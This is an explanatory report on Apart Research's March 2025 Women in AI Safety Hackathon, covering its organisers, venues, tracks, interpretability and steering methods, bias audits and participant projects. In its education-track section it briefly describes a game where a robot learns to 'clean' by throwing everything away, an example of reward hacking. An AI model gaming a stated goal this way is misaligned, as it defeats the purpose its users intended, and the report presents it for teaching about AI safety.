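# Apart Research's Women in AI Safety Hackathon, March 2025

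## How the hackathon was organised and where people took part

The Women in AI Safety Hackathon was a research competition held online and at local venues from Friday 7 to Monday 10 March 2025, over the weekend of International Women's Day. Its main organiser was Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs such events about once a month. Entrants formed small teams, picked a problem in AI safety (research and policy work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm) and wrote a short research report on it. The event had three subject tracks, each with its own prize: public education, the social sciences, and mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a neural network computes its outputs).

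### Apart Research and the sprint format

Apart Research uses "sprint" and "hackathon" interchangeably. Its hackathons end with a written report rather than the usual piece of software, and Apart uses them partly to find new researchers. In a 2025 appeal for donations on the crowdfunding site Manifund, Apart described a path from a weekend sprint to four weeks in a programme called the Studio, where people turn the better ideas into research proposals, and then to a fellowship of three to six months aimed at publishable work. Apart counted 42 sprints, more than 3,500 participants and 22 peer-reviewed publications in two and a half years.

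Apart chose as its success story an entrepreneur who took part in a March 2024 sprint with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and then joined METR's technical staff. Apart credited the move largely to the sprint. It was asking for money at the time, as its funding was due to run out in June 2025, three months after the women's hackathon, so it probably chose its strongest example. It also conceded that the hackathon model might yield fewer new ideas over time. Apart survived, and by October 2026 its *About* page listed more than 50 sprints and 8,700 participants, though the page now put Apart's own research on manipulation by AI systems first.

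To enter a sprint, people register with Apart and then either join its server on Discord, a group-chat service, or go to a jam site, a local venue where a partner group hosts participants for the weekend. Teams often form on the spot. In *Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society*, an announcement for another Apart sprint, Lucie Philippon recalled knowing nobody in the group beforehand, and Akash Kundu described working with people he had never met. People can join partway through, according to Apart Research's *Apart Sprints* page, and Apart offers starter code and project ideas to anyone who comes without their own.

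The team then writes up whatever it has done. *Join the AI governance and interpretability hackathons*, a notice from when Apart called its sprints Alignment Jams, allowed teams of one to five people and asked for a PDF report, which specialists such as the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda might review. Apart's judges have usually scored reports on some version of three criteria: how far the project advances its topic, how much it could matter for AI safety, and whether the work is good and reproducible.

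Any account of how closely the women's hackathon followed this pattern is partly a guess, because the host groups in Paris, Dubai and Groningen published no judging criteria, timetable of talks, or names of judges or mentors. The Paris and Dubai groups sent entrants to Apart's event page for details. The usual criteria are therefore the best available guide to what the judges looked for, though the first was probably adapted to each track.

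Apart invites some teams to expand their hackathon reports into blog posts, which also serve as their applications to the Studio. The posts are due 13 to 15 days after the invitation. Apart Research's *Blogpost Studio Application* recommends using that time to make plots clearer, add more samples, analyse uncertainty, and compare the work with the most similar earlier research. It warns against changing the method, because teams that try are likely to take on more than they can finish. These recommendations suggest that Apart expects a weekend's research to be rough.

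### The organisers and the rules of entry

Apart, BlueDot Impact and Women Who Do Data jointly organised the hackathon, according to 42AI's *Hackathon Women in AI Safety Research*, which gives the fullest list of organisers. 42AI is the artificial intelligence association at 42, a programming school in Paris. BlueDot Impact runs courses on AI safety and describes itself in *Hackathon*, its notice for a separate event, as "building the workforce needed to safely navigate AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can).

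Women Who Do Data (W2D2) is a smaller and more informal body. Its *About Us* page describes a cooperative for women and underrepresented people who work in data and AI, in which members vote on financial and managerial roles. When W2D2 wrote the page, its board was paying the costs from its own resources and had not yet secured charitable status in the United States.

W2D2 listed the organisers slightly differently. In a Bluesky post on 13 February, Women Who Do Data (2025) said it was hosting the hackathon with Apart and Goodfire, an interpretability company, and left out BlueDot. Both lists include Apart and W2D2. Goodfire sponsored the interpretability track and BlueDot the education track, so the organisers may not have distinguished clearly between organising and sponsoring.

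W2D2 also helped people prepare by advertising two sessions that beginners could attend before the weekend. On 20 February it advertised an online introduction to AI safety and to BlueDot's track, for both beginners and experts. Two days later it advertised a session on how AI behaves and affects society, a subject close to that of the social sciences track.

In Paris, 42AI opened the event to women and men and required no experience of AI safety. Women in Tech Dubai, in its notice *Women in AI Safety Hackathon*, welcomed all genders and skill levels and required no experience of AI at all. Both groups particularly encouraged women and underrepresented groups to come, but neither mentioned places or prizes reserved for women. Apart describes all its sprints as open to anyone, so the entry rule was the usual one. This event differed in its date, its partnership with W2D2 and the people the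 organisers made a special effort to invite.

42AI justified the focus on women by saying that AI systems are growing more powerful and more widespread, and so "diverse perspectives in their development and safety mechanisms are more crucial than ever". It didn't explain what a more varied group of researchers would notice that the present one misses. W2D2 made a more testable claim when describing its own mission, blaming bias in AI systems partly on a lack of diversity among the engineers who build them. However, it offered no evidence for this, and bias is only one of the harms that AI safety researchers study.

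The chance to make contacts was another, simpler reason. 42AI promised participants that they could work with leading women in the field, get advice from experienced professionals and present ideas to people from industry. Those contacts could be worth having for someone trying to enter a field where she knows nobody, whether or not her perspective differs from anyone else's.

### Prizes, computing credits and help

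The winning team in each of the three tracks received $600, for a total of $1,800. Prizes were a small part of the cost of a sprint. Apart told donors in 2025 that $50,000 would pay for three sprints, or nearly $17,000 each.

Participants also received $400 in credits from Lambda Labs, a company that rents out computing power over the internet. The credits were especially useful for the interpretability track, because examining the inside of a language model can take more computing power than a laptop has. The hosts gave different accounts of who got the $400. 42AI promised it to participants on its booking page for the Paris site, *Women in AI Safety Hackathon* (2025), and Women in Tech Dubai promised it to "all participants", but W2D2 promised it to each team.

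Credit of $400 per person would total $140,000 at list price for 350 people, while $400 per team would total $28,000 if the same people worked in teams of five. Apart's funding appeal slightly favours the per-team reading, because it describes free computing from Lambda as going to every team, although it gives the amount as $5,000.

Women in Tech Dubai told entrants that they could ask questions at any hour in a Discord help channel, attend office hours with mentors, and use another channel to find teammates elsewhere in the world. 42AI planned its own Discord server so that people coming to the Paris site could share resources and form teams before the weekend.

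### The jam sites

A local host arranges the room and publicises the event, and in return its members get company and a fixed place to work. Local venues can also reach people whom an online event would miss. AI Safety México ran simultaneous venues in Mérida and Guadalajara for a later Apart sprint, the 2026 Global South AI Safety Hackathon. It found the extra logistics worthwhile because an event in one city would have excluded whole communities.

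At least three groups advertised jam sites for the women's hackathon.

In Paris, 42AI hosted participants at the 42 school on Boulevard Bessières, in the 17th arrondissement. The site was open from 10 AM to 7 PM on Saturday 8 and Sunday 9 March, so anyone working on the Friday or Monday had to do so elsewhere. Participants had to register with both Apart and 42AI and bring their own laptops. The booking page lists 45 attendees.

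**Dubai.** Women in Tech Dubai hosted participants at CodersHQ, on the ground floor of Emirates Towers. People could form teams there at the kickoff or take part remotely. The organisers' notice gave no opening hours.

**Groningen.** The AI Safety Initiative Groningen (AISIG), a local group in the north of the Netherlands, offered its headquarters at Hereplein 4. On its *Hackathon* page, AISIG described the three tracks in more detail than the other hosts did. The page had its own sign-up form and did not mention prizes or credits. The group already ran other events and had scheduled a talk on AI and the future of work for 5 March, two days before the hackathon began.

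42AI was the only one of the three hosts to publish an account of the weekend, *Hackathon Women in AI Safety*. In it, 42AI reported five team submissions from Paris and said that most of the participants had never tried to write a research paper before. 42AI had not hosted a research hackathon before, and said it would gladly do so again.

### How many people took part

The only worldwide figure also comes from 42AI, which wrote that the event "gathered more than 350 participants". If that is right, the sprint was large by Apart's standards. The totals in Apart's 2025 appeal average about 83 participants per sprint. The monthly figure Apart gave at the time, which presumably reflects its more recent events, was a little over 200.

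It is less clear what 42AI meant by a participant. It could be someone who registered, someone who joined on Discord or at a jam site, or someone who submitted a report, and these numbers differ widely for Apart's sprints. In November 2025 Apart Research (2025) reported more than 5,000 participants and 485 research reports across 45 hackathons, or about one report for every ten participants. Even if every report had come from a full team of five, fewer than half of the participants would have submitted one. Apart's 2026 totals, with more than 1,700 projects, give a ratio nearer one to five, so either far more teams now finish or Apart has changed what it counts. It is therefore safest to read 350 as a count of people who signed up or joined in at some point, and the number who submitted was probably a good deal smaller.

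The Paris figures also suggest that some people booked a place and never came. The five submissions list fifteen names, a third of the 45 people on the booking page. By contrast, *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* records that 25 of the 33 people who came on the first day of the 2026 Global South sprint in Bogotá submitted a report. They were beginners too, and only two of the 13 who answered a survey beforehand had published work on AI safety. The Paris teams may have found the task harder or given up sooner, but absences seem likelier, since a booking page generally counts everyone who booked and isn't corrected for attendance.

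None of the three hosts published how many participants were women, so there is no way to tell whether the invitation changed who came.

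## The three tracks and the research they asked for

The organisers gave entrants a good deal of freedom. Even the list from AISIG, the Groningen host, had only three one-line tasks per track. Most named a kind of project, such as a game or a visualisation tool, and teams could choose the question.

### Mechanistic interpretability

AISIG listed three options for teams in this track, which Goodfire sponsored. They could study the inside of AI models with current techniques, develop ways to steer and edit models, or build interactive tools that help people see how a model behaves. The last option was close to Goodfire's own work. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a chat interface the company had built for Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, with controls for changing the model's internals. Apart Research later told funders that a hackathon could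 test Goodfire's tools, so the company probably wanted users as well as research.

These internals are mostly activations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, revises the list at each layer, and uses the final version to predict the next token. The numbers in these lists are the activations. One number rarely means much by itself, probably because a model handles far more concepts than it has numbers per token, so each number must help represent many concepts. Goodfire conceded that this explanation was still largely an intuition.

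A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that tries to undo the mixing. It takes a list of activations, h, and converts it into a longer list, f, whose entries are called features. It then tries to rebuild h from f:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, ĥ is the rebuilt version of h, and training sets the values of W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂. Training aims to make the following quantity small:

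‖h − ĥ‖² + β(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term penalises rebuilding h inaccurately. The second penalises using many features at once, and β sets the balance between the two. The autoencoder therefore has to describe each activation list with only a few features. Ideally, each feature then matches something a person would recognise, such as a formal tone or a mention of a city.

Features come without names, so Goodfire collected passages that activated each one and asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, what they had in common. Goodfire then checked labels by testing whether they were enough to distinguish passages that activated the feature from passages that didn't. The method worked poorly for many of the most influential features, which often respond to punctuation or special formatting tokens. Claude tended to describe the punctuation mark and miss the information that the model being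 studied was storing there.

Steering goes a step further and changes the activations while the model runs. The usual formula is

h′ = h + αv

where v is a direction associated with some concept and α is the strength of the push. The simplest way to find v is to average the activations on text that contains the concept, average them on text that doesn't, and subtract.

As an illustration, take an imaginary model with only three activations per token. Suppose they average (1, 4, 5) on friendly text and (1, 1, 1) on other text. The difference is (0, 3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, v = (0, 0.6, 0.8). If the current token has h = (2, 1, 0) and the team chooses α = 5, then

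h′ = (2, 1, 0) + 5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 4, 4).

The first number stays the same because it had nothing to do with friendliness. The remaining layers use h′, and the reply should be friendlier. Doubling α would strengthen the effect but increase the risk of nonsense.

Turning up a feature in a sparse autoencoder uses the same sum, where v is the direction the autoencoder has learned for that feature. Goodfire found that some features reliably changed the model's behaviour while others that looked very similar did almost nothing. Suppressing a behaviour was often harder than encouraging it, because a team might have to turn down several near-duplicate features.

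A weekend was enough for a small experiment in which a team chose a behaviour, found features that seemed related to it, changed them and compared the replies. Few teams would have had time to train a good autoencoder, so most would have needed a ready-made one. Goodfire withdrew its demo interface and API in February 2026, so anyone repeating a project that relied on them would now need other tools.

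### Whether steering beats asking

Teams that chose steering had a recent reason for caution. In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with the much simpler method of telling the model what to do in *AxBench*. They tried to make two of Google's small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, work each of 500 concepts into answers to ordinary requests. Another language model then gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it addressed the request and how fluent it was.

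The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, so one low mark pulls it down more than it would an ordinary average. An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 ÷ (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and an answer with any zero gets zero. Prompting averaged 0.894. The best steering method, which learned its direction through training, averaged 0.543. Subtraction of averages scored 0.239 and sparse autoencoders 0.165. Stronger steering consistently made the answers less relevant to the request.

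The same directions were far better at detecting concepts than at producing them. Subtracting averages did slightly better than a prompted model at identifying passages that contained a concept. The evidence was therefore more encouraging for teams that wanted to monitor a model than for teams that wanted to control one.

Sparse autoencoders have done better in later work. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, nearly tripled the autoencoders' AxBench scores by choosing features according to their effect on the model's output. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled features using the tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts. This made steering about as effective as a common form of fine-tuning (further training of the model), but still less effective than prompting.

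Other researchers improved the steering itself. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a new training method to substantially narrow the gap between steering and prompting. They also found that steering a model away from a concept could keep working under hostile prompts that overcame an ordinary instruction. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that a prompt changes activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas most steering methods apply the same push at every token. A method trained to imitate the uneven pattern beat prompting on AxBench, scoring 0.871 to 0.731 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.120 to 1.075 on the larger one, though its answers on the smaller model were noticeably less relevant.

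That result has held up only in part. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including Heyman and Vandeputte's, and also measured damage to performance in areas such as mathematics, general knowledge and safety. Any steering method that expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage overall.

The answer also depends on the goal of the steering. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) found in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* that prompting still scored higher than steering on AxBench, by 1.03 to 0.84 on Gemma-2-9B. But on a test that rewards answers for being both truthful and informative, their steering method scored 92.2 out of 100 on the same model, while prompting scored 71.9, below the 79.5 the model scored with neither. Their prompt was a short generic instruction, while they tuned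 the steering for each concept, so a better prompt might have closed some of the gap. Still, it makes sense that a model can follow an instruction to mention baseball more easily than an instruction to answer correctly.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models, since researchers need access to the activations. For these models, prompting is still the sensible default, and a weekend project that claimed to control a model by steering should have included a prompt for comparison. A project that aimed to understand the model had less need to outperform prompting, because steering can check a feature's label in a way that prompting can't. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage", but they also point out that if changing a feature changes the output as its label predicts, the label is probably right.

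### Public education

The education track suited its sponsor, BlueDot Impact, whose courses depend on reaching newcomers. Apart also listed finding talent for those courses as something a partner could gain from a hackathon. AISIG asked for games about AI safety for people without a technical background, a platform to match newcomers with mentors, and tools for self-assessment and planning what to learn next.

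Two games with no known connection to the hackathon illustrate the first task. In *Breakable Machine*, a classroom game for learners aged 10 to 15, students change their appearance or surroundings until an image classifier makes a confident mistake. A display shows which parts of the picture the classifier relied on. Manifund's *Project B2-Boop* is a funding proposal for a virtual pet, a clumsy robot that the player trains to do housework. The robot might learn to clean the house by throwing everything away. This is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In both games the player runs into the problem before hearing the explanation, and a small team could build a rough version of such a game in a weekend.

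A team could build a sign-up form and a matching rule for the mentorship platform in two days, but experienced people with time to mentor are scarce, and software doesn't create more of them. Self-assessment tools are more manageable. A basic one would be a quiz that identifies what a learner doesn't know and suggests relevant reading.

Building such a tool is much easier than showing that it teaches anything. There was also little earlier evidence to draw on. Ding and Holland (2025), who designed a board game about AI for families, described research on teaching people about AI as "still in its infancy". Asking players whether they enjoyed a game or found it clear helps improve the design, but players can enjoy a game without learning anything from it.

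A better test would randomly assign people either to play the game or to read an article on the same material for the same length of time, and give everyone the same short exam before and after. Suppose the players go from 4 out of 10 to 7, while the readers go from 4 to 6.5. The players would have gained three points, but only half a point more than the readers. Some questions should use situations that appear in neither the game nor the article, to check whether people can apply the idea. Repeating the exam a few weeks later would show whether they remember it.

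A small trial could also easily miss a half-point advantage. If individual gains typically vary by about two points either way, a comparison of ten players with ten readers has a margin of error of nearly two points. Detecting the advantage reliably would take around 250 people in each group. No weekend team could arrange that, so the most one could reasonably ask of an entry was a working prototype, some observation of people using it, and a plan for a proper trial.

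### Social sciences

Neither AISIG nor 42AI named a sponsor for the third track. AISIG asked teams to explore AI cognition through psychology and behavioural science, which 42AI called "machine psychology", or to analyse AI's effects on society, ethics and governance. AISIG also listed a contribution to interdisciplinary research, which could describe either kind of work.

The name comes from *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), which proposed treating language models as participants in psychology experiments. The researcher varies the question, records the answers and infers something about how the model reaches them. For a weekend project, this has a practical advantage over interpretability because it doesn't require access to activations, so a team can study a commercial model whose developer keeps its internals secret.

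A framing test is a good example. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people tend to avoid risk when a choice is described in terms of gains and take risks when it is described in terms of losses, even if the outcomes are identical. Their best-known scenario, about a disease that threatens 600 people, is very likely in language models' training data. A team would need a new scenario, because Hagendorff and colleagues warn that a model may reproduce the familiar answer to one it has been trained on.

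Suppose, then, that a flood threatens 900 manuscripts and an archivist must choose between two plans. The model sees one of these versions:

| Version | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 300 manuscripts survive | One chance in three that all 900 survive, two in three that none do |
| Loss | 600 manuscripts perish | One chance in three that none perish, two in three that all 900 do |

Both plans save 300 manuscripts on average, and the two rows describe the same facts. A model that responded only to the facts would choose plan A equally often with either wording. The framing effect is the difference between the rates at which the model chooses plan A under the two wordings. If a model chose plan A in 160 of 200 trials with the gain wording and in 90 of 200 with the loss wording (invented figures), the effect would be 80% − 45% = 35 percentage points, in the same direction as is usual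 for people.

Several other things could produce that gap. Models can favour whatever comes last in a prompt, so the team should swap the order of the plans in half the trials. Small changes of wording can also shift the answers, so the team should compare two gain versions with trivial differences in wording. If those also differ by 30 points, the 35-point gap is little evidence that framing the outcome as a gain or a loss matters. Twenty different stories with ten trials each would be more informative than 200 trials of the manuscript story, which might show only how the model responds to floods in archives. "300 survive" could also mean "at least 300". A version that gives both the number that survive and the number lost would show whether the model had read it that way.

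Even a clear framing effect would not show that a model has anything like a fear of loss, because the model could have absorbed the habit from human writing. The effect may also be absent from current models. Hagendorff and colleagues write that GPT-3, a 2020 model, shared some human biases that had largely disappeared from the newest models by 2024. They suggest that the later models may reason better or may have already seen the tests.

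More recently, *The Personality Illusion* (2025) warned that a model's answers to a personality questionnaire can differ from how it behaves. The paper recommends combining behavioural experiments with interpretability, which would join two of the hackathon's tracks.

The society track was broad enough to admit almost anything from a survey to a policy proposal. An audit is one kind of project that fits a weekend. It uses much the same method as the framing test, changing one detail that shouldn't matter and checking whether the output changes. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, from the American think tank Brookings, describes an audit of three language models across nine occupations. Résumés with men's names did better in 14 of the 27 tests for gender bias and those with women's names did better in three, with no difference in the other ten. The racial gap was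 wider, with white-associated names ahead in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%.

A student team could run a smaller version in a day by swapping the names on invented résumés to see how a model ranks the applicants. How much those rankings affect who gets a job depends on how employers use them. A team would need hiring records to study that, and it could hardly get them over a weekend.

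## The projects, the prizes and what followed

The organisers and host groups do not seem to have published the names of the teams that won the three $600 prizes, or what the judges thought of their work. 42AI listed five entries from Paris with their authors, and Apart Research posted abstracts of three projects dated 10 March 2025, the last day of the hackathon. One title appears on both lists, so together they cover seven projects.

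The three abstracts were probably all entries to the hackathon, though Apart's listing doesn't name the event they came from. The date fits, and so do the subjects of at least two. One team used software from Goodfire and another designed a tool for BlueDot's courses, and both organisations sponsored tracks.

### The Paris submissions

| Title | Team | Subject, according to 42AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI bias in resume screening | Inès Aliane, Mauro Abidal | AI biases |
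| Medical Agent Controller | Quentin Marquet, Ouafae Moudni, Shakthivel Murugavel, Xavier Charles, Elise Racine | Guardrails for medical chatbots |
| Neuronal Pathway Coverage | Garance Colomer, Luc Chan, Sacha Lahlou, Leina Corporan Miath | Coverage of neuronal pathways |
| Identification of AI-generated content | Yvan Bondar, Bakyt Naurzalinov | Disinformation and fake news |
| AI-Powered Policymaking: Behavioral Nudges and Democratic Accountability | Jana Dagher, Michel Chbeir | Behavioural nudges to raise awareness |

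42AI listed the subjects in one sentence without matching them to the titles, but the matches are fairly obvious. Guardrails are checks that stop a chatbot from giving answers it shouldn't. A nudge is a change in how someone presents a choice, meant to influence people without removing any option. In software testing, coverage is the share of a program that a set of tests runs, and researchers have applied the same idea to neural networks.

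At least three of the five teams chose harms from AI products that people already use. None of the titles mentions the loss of control over much more capable systems, which worries many AI safety researchers. This may reflect what the participants cared about. Testing something that already exists may also be easier for people writing their first research paper, as most of the Paris participants were. 42AI described no methods or results, so only the résumé project can be assessed, from its abstract on Apart's page.

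### Bias in résumé screening

The résumé team gave a language model job applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a man's or a woman's name. When it was unclear whether the applicant's skills fitted the job, the model responded more positively to men's names, and the difference was statistically significant.

The team worked from the model's logits, which are the scores a model gives to each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. Suppose the model has to say yes or no to interviewing someone, and let d be its score for "yes" minus its score for "no". If those are the only two answers, the probability of "yes" is

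1 / (1 + e^(−d))

In a hypothetical case, d is −1.0 for a résumé with a woman's name and −0.6 for the same résumé with a man's name. The probabilities of "yes" are then 27% and 35%. Anyone who looked only at the more likely answer would see two rejections and no bias, but the logits show a preference for the man.

The formula may also explain more simply why the bias appeared in ambiguous cases. An advantage of 0.4 raises an applicant's chances from 50% to 60% if d starts at zero, but only from 95% to 97% if d starts at 3. A model with a small, constant preference for men would therefore look nearly fair on clear cases and biased on borderline ones. The more natural reading of the abstract is that the model falls back on gender when it is unsure. Borderline women would lose out under either explanation, but the team could distinguish the two by checking whether the gap in d itself grows as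 the match between skills and job becomes less clear.

The abstract lists three statistical analyses. A t-test compares two averages, analysis of variance (ANOVA) compares several, and logistic regression estimates how much each factor, such as the name or the match in skills, changes the odds of a positive answer. With any of them, a statistically significant difference can still be small. A model can answer the same question thousands of times, and with about 20,000 independent answers for each sex, even a difference between 50% and 51% would be significant. The abstract doesn't give the size of the effect, the number of résumés or the name of the model.

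The abstract calls this mechanistic interpretability, which is also debatable. The team used Ember, Goodfire's interface for examining and changing a model's features, but compared logits, which are the last thing a model computes before it answers. Comparing logits makes the audit more sensitive but doesn't explain how the model treats names. To explain that, the team would have had to find features that respond to the applicant's gender, turn them down and see whether the gap closed.

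Still, the finding is believable because it points in the same direction as the much larger Brookings audit. The team recommended anonymising résumés, building fairness constraints into hiring systems and auditing those systems continuously. Anonymising is the cheapest of these and would remove the one thing the team varied, though other details, such as membership of a women's sports team, can still reveal an applicant's gender.

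### BUGgy and the Bluesky classifier

The second abstract describes *BUGgy*, a learning game to accompany BlueDot's AI safety courses. The game is close to those AISIG asked for in the education track. Players practise the course material and answer open-ended reflection questions, which the team wrote to test different levels of comprehension.

The team evaluated its prototype with a questionnaire about the design and with cognitive walk-throughs, in which someone goes through a task step by step while the evaluator checks whether a new user would know what to do next. The team concluded that the tool was a promising supplement to discussion-based courses. Both methods are sensible ways to find usability problems, but they don't measure whether anyone learned more.

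As a supplement to a course, the game mainly helps people who already have a place. This also weakens the abstract's case for it, which begins with people who can't take a course because they have no local group nearby or the online versions have few places. The game might work for someone studying alone, but then it would have to replace the discussion as well as add to it, and the team would need to test it on people who weren't taking the course.

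The third project, *An Interpretable Classifier based on Large scale Social Network Analysis*, used posts from the social network Bluesky. The team built a financial classifier, presumably one that picks out posts about finance, from the features of a sparse autoencoder. The abstract calls the classifier simple and easy to train. The usual simple choice is a weighted sum:

score = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

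Each f is the strength of one feature in the post, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. If the score is high enough, the classifier labels the post as financial. Suppose a feature for share prices has a weight of 3 and a feature for cooking has a weight of −2. A reader can then see why a post about the price of eggs gets a middling score, whereas an ordinary neural network's score is much harder to explain.

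This was a sensible use of the technique, since detection had worked much better than steering in AxBench. But the classifier is only as readable as its features' labels, which are often poor, and the abstract reports no accuracy. The obvious comparison is with a classifier that counts words such as "shares" and "dividend", which would be just as easy to read and might do nearly as well on a topic with such a distinctive vocabulary.

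### From a sprint to the Studio and the Fellowship

Teams that do well in a sprint can continue into Apart's two longer programmes, the Studio and then the Fellowship. According to Apart Research's *A Global AI Safety Research Community*, Apart usually invites the top 5 to 20% of projects to the Studio. After writing a blog post, teams spend about five weeks trying variations on their idea and drafting a fundable proposal. About 40% of Studio participants go on to the Fellowship, which provides a research project manager. The whole route takes four to eight months. These terms may not have been exactly the same in March 2025.

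Both programmes are remote and require at least ten hours a week. By default Apart pays no stipend, though it covers computing and conference travel costs and helps teams apply for grants. Its participants have a median of 4.3 years of professional experience, and 74% have jobs. The women's hackathon invited people with no experience, so its entrants may have been less likely than usual to be accepted, or to have ten unpaid hours a week to spare.

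Apart Research defends the narrow route as deliberate. It wants many people to try research and then wants to spend its money on the few who do best, and it argues that the rest still leave with some experience and a report to show for it. The costs explain some of this. Apart put the price of supporting one more person at about $1,000 in the Studio and $5,000 in the Fellowship, while $12,500 would pay for a whole hackathon for more than 300 people, or about $42 each. (It also gave the free computing at its hackathons as $400 per team, which supports W2D2's account of the credits.)

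Apart's totals cover all its events:

| | November 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sprints | 45 | more than 50 |
| Participants | more than 5,000 | more than 8,700 |
| Reports or projects submitted | 485 | more than 1,700 |
| Fellows | 105 | more than 100 |
| Publications | 22 (peer-reviewed) | more than 60 |
| Job placements | 30 | not given |

Apart Research's reported number of publications almost tripled in less than a year, probably because of how they were counted. Apart no longer describes the publications as peer-reviewed. The earlier figure was probably also out of date, because Apart had already claimed 22 publications in its funding appeal months earlier and had reported new acceptances since.

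Thirty placements among more than 5,000 participants is fewer than one in 160, so Apart's case for the programmes rests heavily on individual stories. Zainab Ali Majid moved from digital forensics to founding a company, Asymmetric Security, and traces all her work in AI security to Apart. Luke Marks, who became a research fellow at Anthropic, estimated that the Fellowship had advanced his career by one and a half to two years. Both are well placed to judge what helped them, but Apart chose their stories because they succeeded, and people with several years of professional experience might have entered the field without Apart.

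### Later work

Neither Apart nor any host group seems to have publicly linked a later paper, a place in the Studio or Fellowship, or a job to the women's hackathon. Enough time has passed for such results to appear, since a team that went straight through the Studio and Fellowship would have finished between July and November 2025.

Even ordinary follow-up would have been small, however. At Apart's November 2025 average of about one report per ten participants, 350 people would have produced about 35 reports. Two to seven of those would have earned an invitation to the Studio, and one to three would have led to the Fellowship. The lower figures seem more likely, because Apart had supported only 45 hackathon participants in the Studio since December 2024, about four per monthly sprint.

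Apart could also easily have missed a success, or reported one without saying which event it came from. In November 2025 it listed four papers by its teams at workshops of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, including one singled out at the interpretability workshop. The timing would fit a project from March, but Apart didn't say which sprints the papers came from. It admitted that it had tracked little about participants at local sites, and said organisers in Paris and elsewhere had told it about several people who changed careers after its events. This is the closest there is to a report of a career change from the women's hackathon, but Apart didn't name the Paris organisers or the events, and the changes may be unrelated to the hackathon.

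AI Safety México kept better records of a later sprint, the 2026 Global South hackathon. It reported that one entry from its venues ranked in the top 20% worldwide and four in the top half, although almost nobody there had done AI safety research before. Apart chose one of the Mexican projects for the Fellowship, so beginners can evidently get that far, though few do. That project was about how a middle-sized power could protect its sovereignty over AI.

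The Bogotá site of the same hackathon cost $104 per participant, according to *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*. If that figure is an average over the 33 people who came on the first day, the site cost about $3,400, or $137 for each of the 25 who submitted a report. These figures aren't directly comparable with Apart's $42 because they cover local costs and Apart's covers central costs.

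The main difficulty in Bogotá was the organiser's lack of time rather than money. The organiser had a full-time job and did the outreach, mentoring and follow-up at night and on weekends. Participants wanted to keep working after the event, but a part-time volunteer couldn't give them enough help to do so. The organiser had a reason to stress this, having asked for funding to do the work full-time, but the problem is plausible for any site that depends on volunteers.
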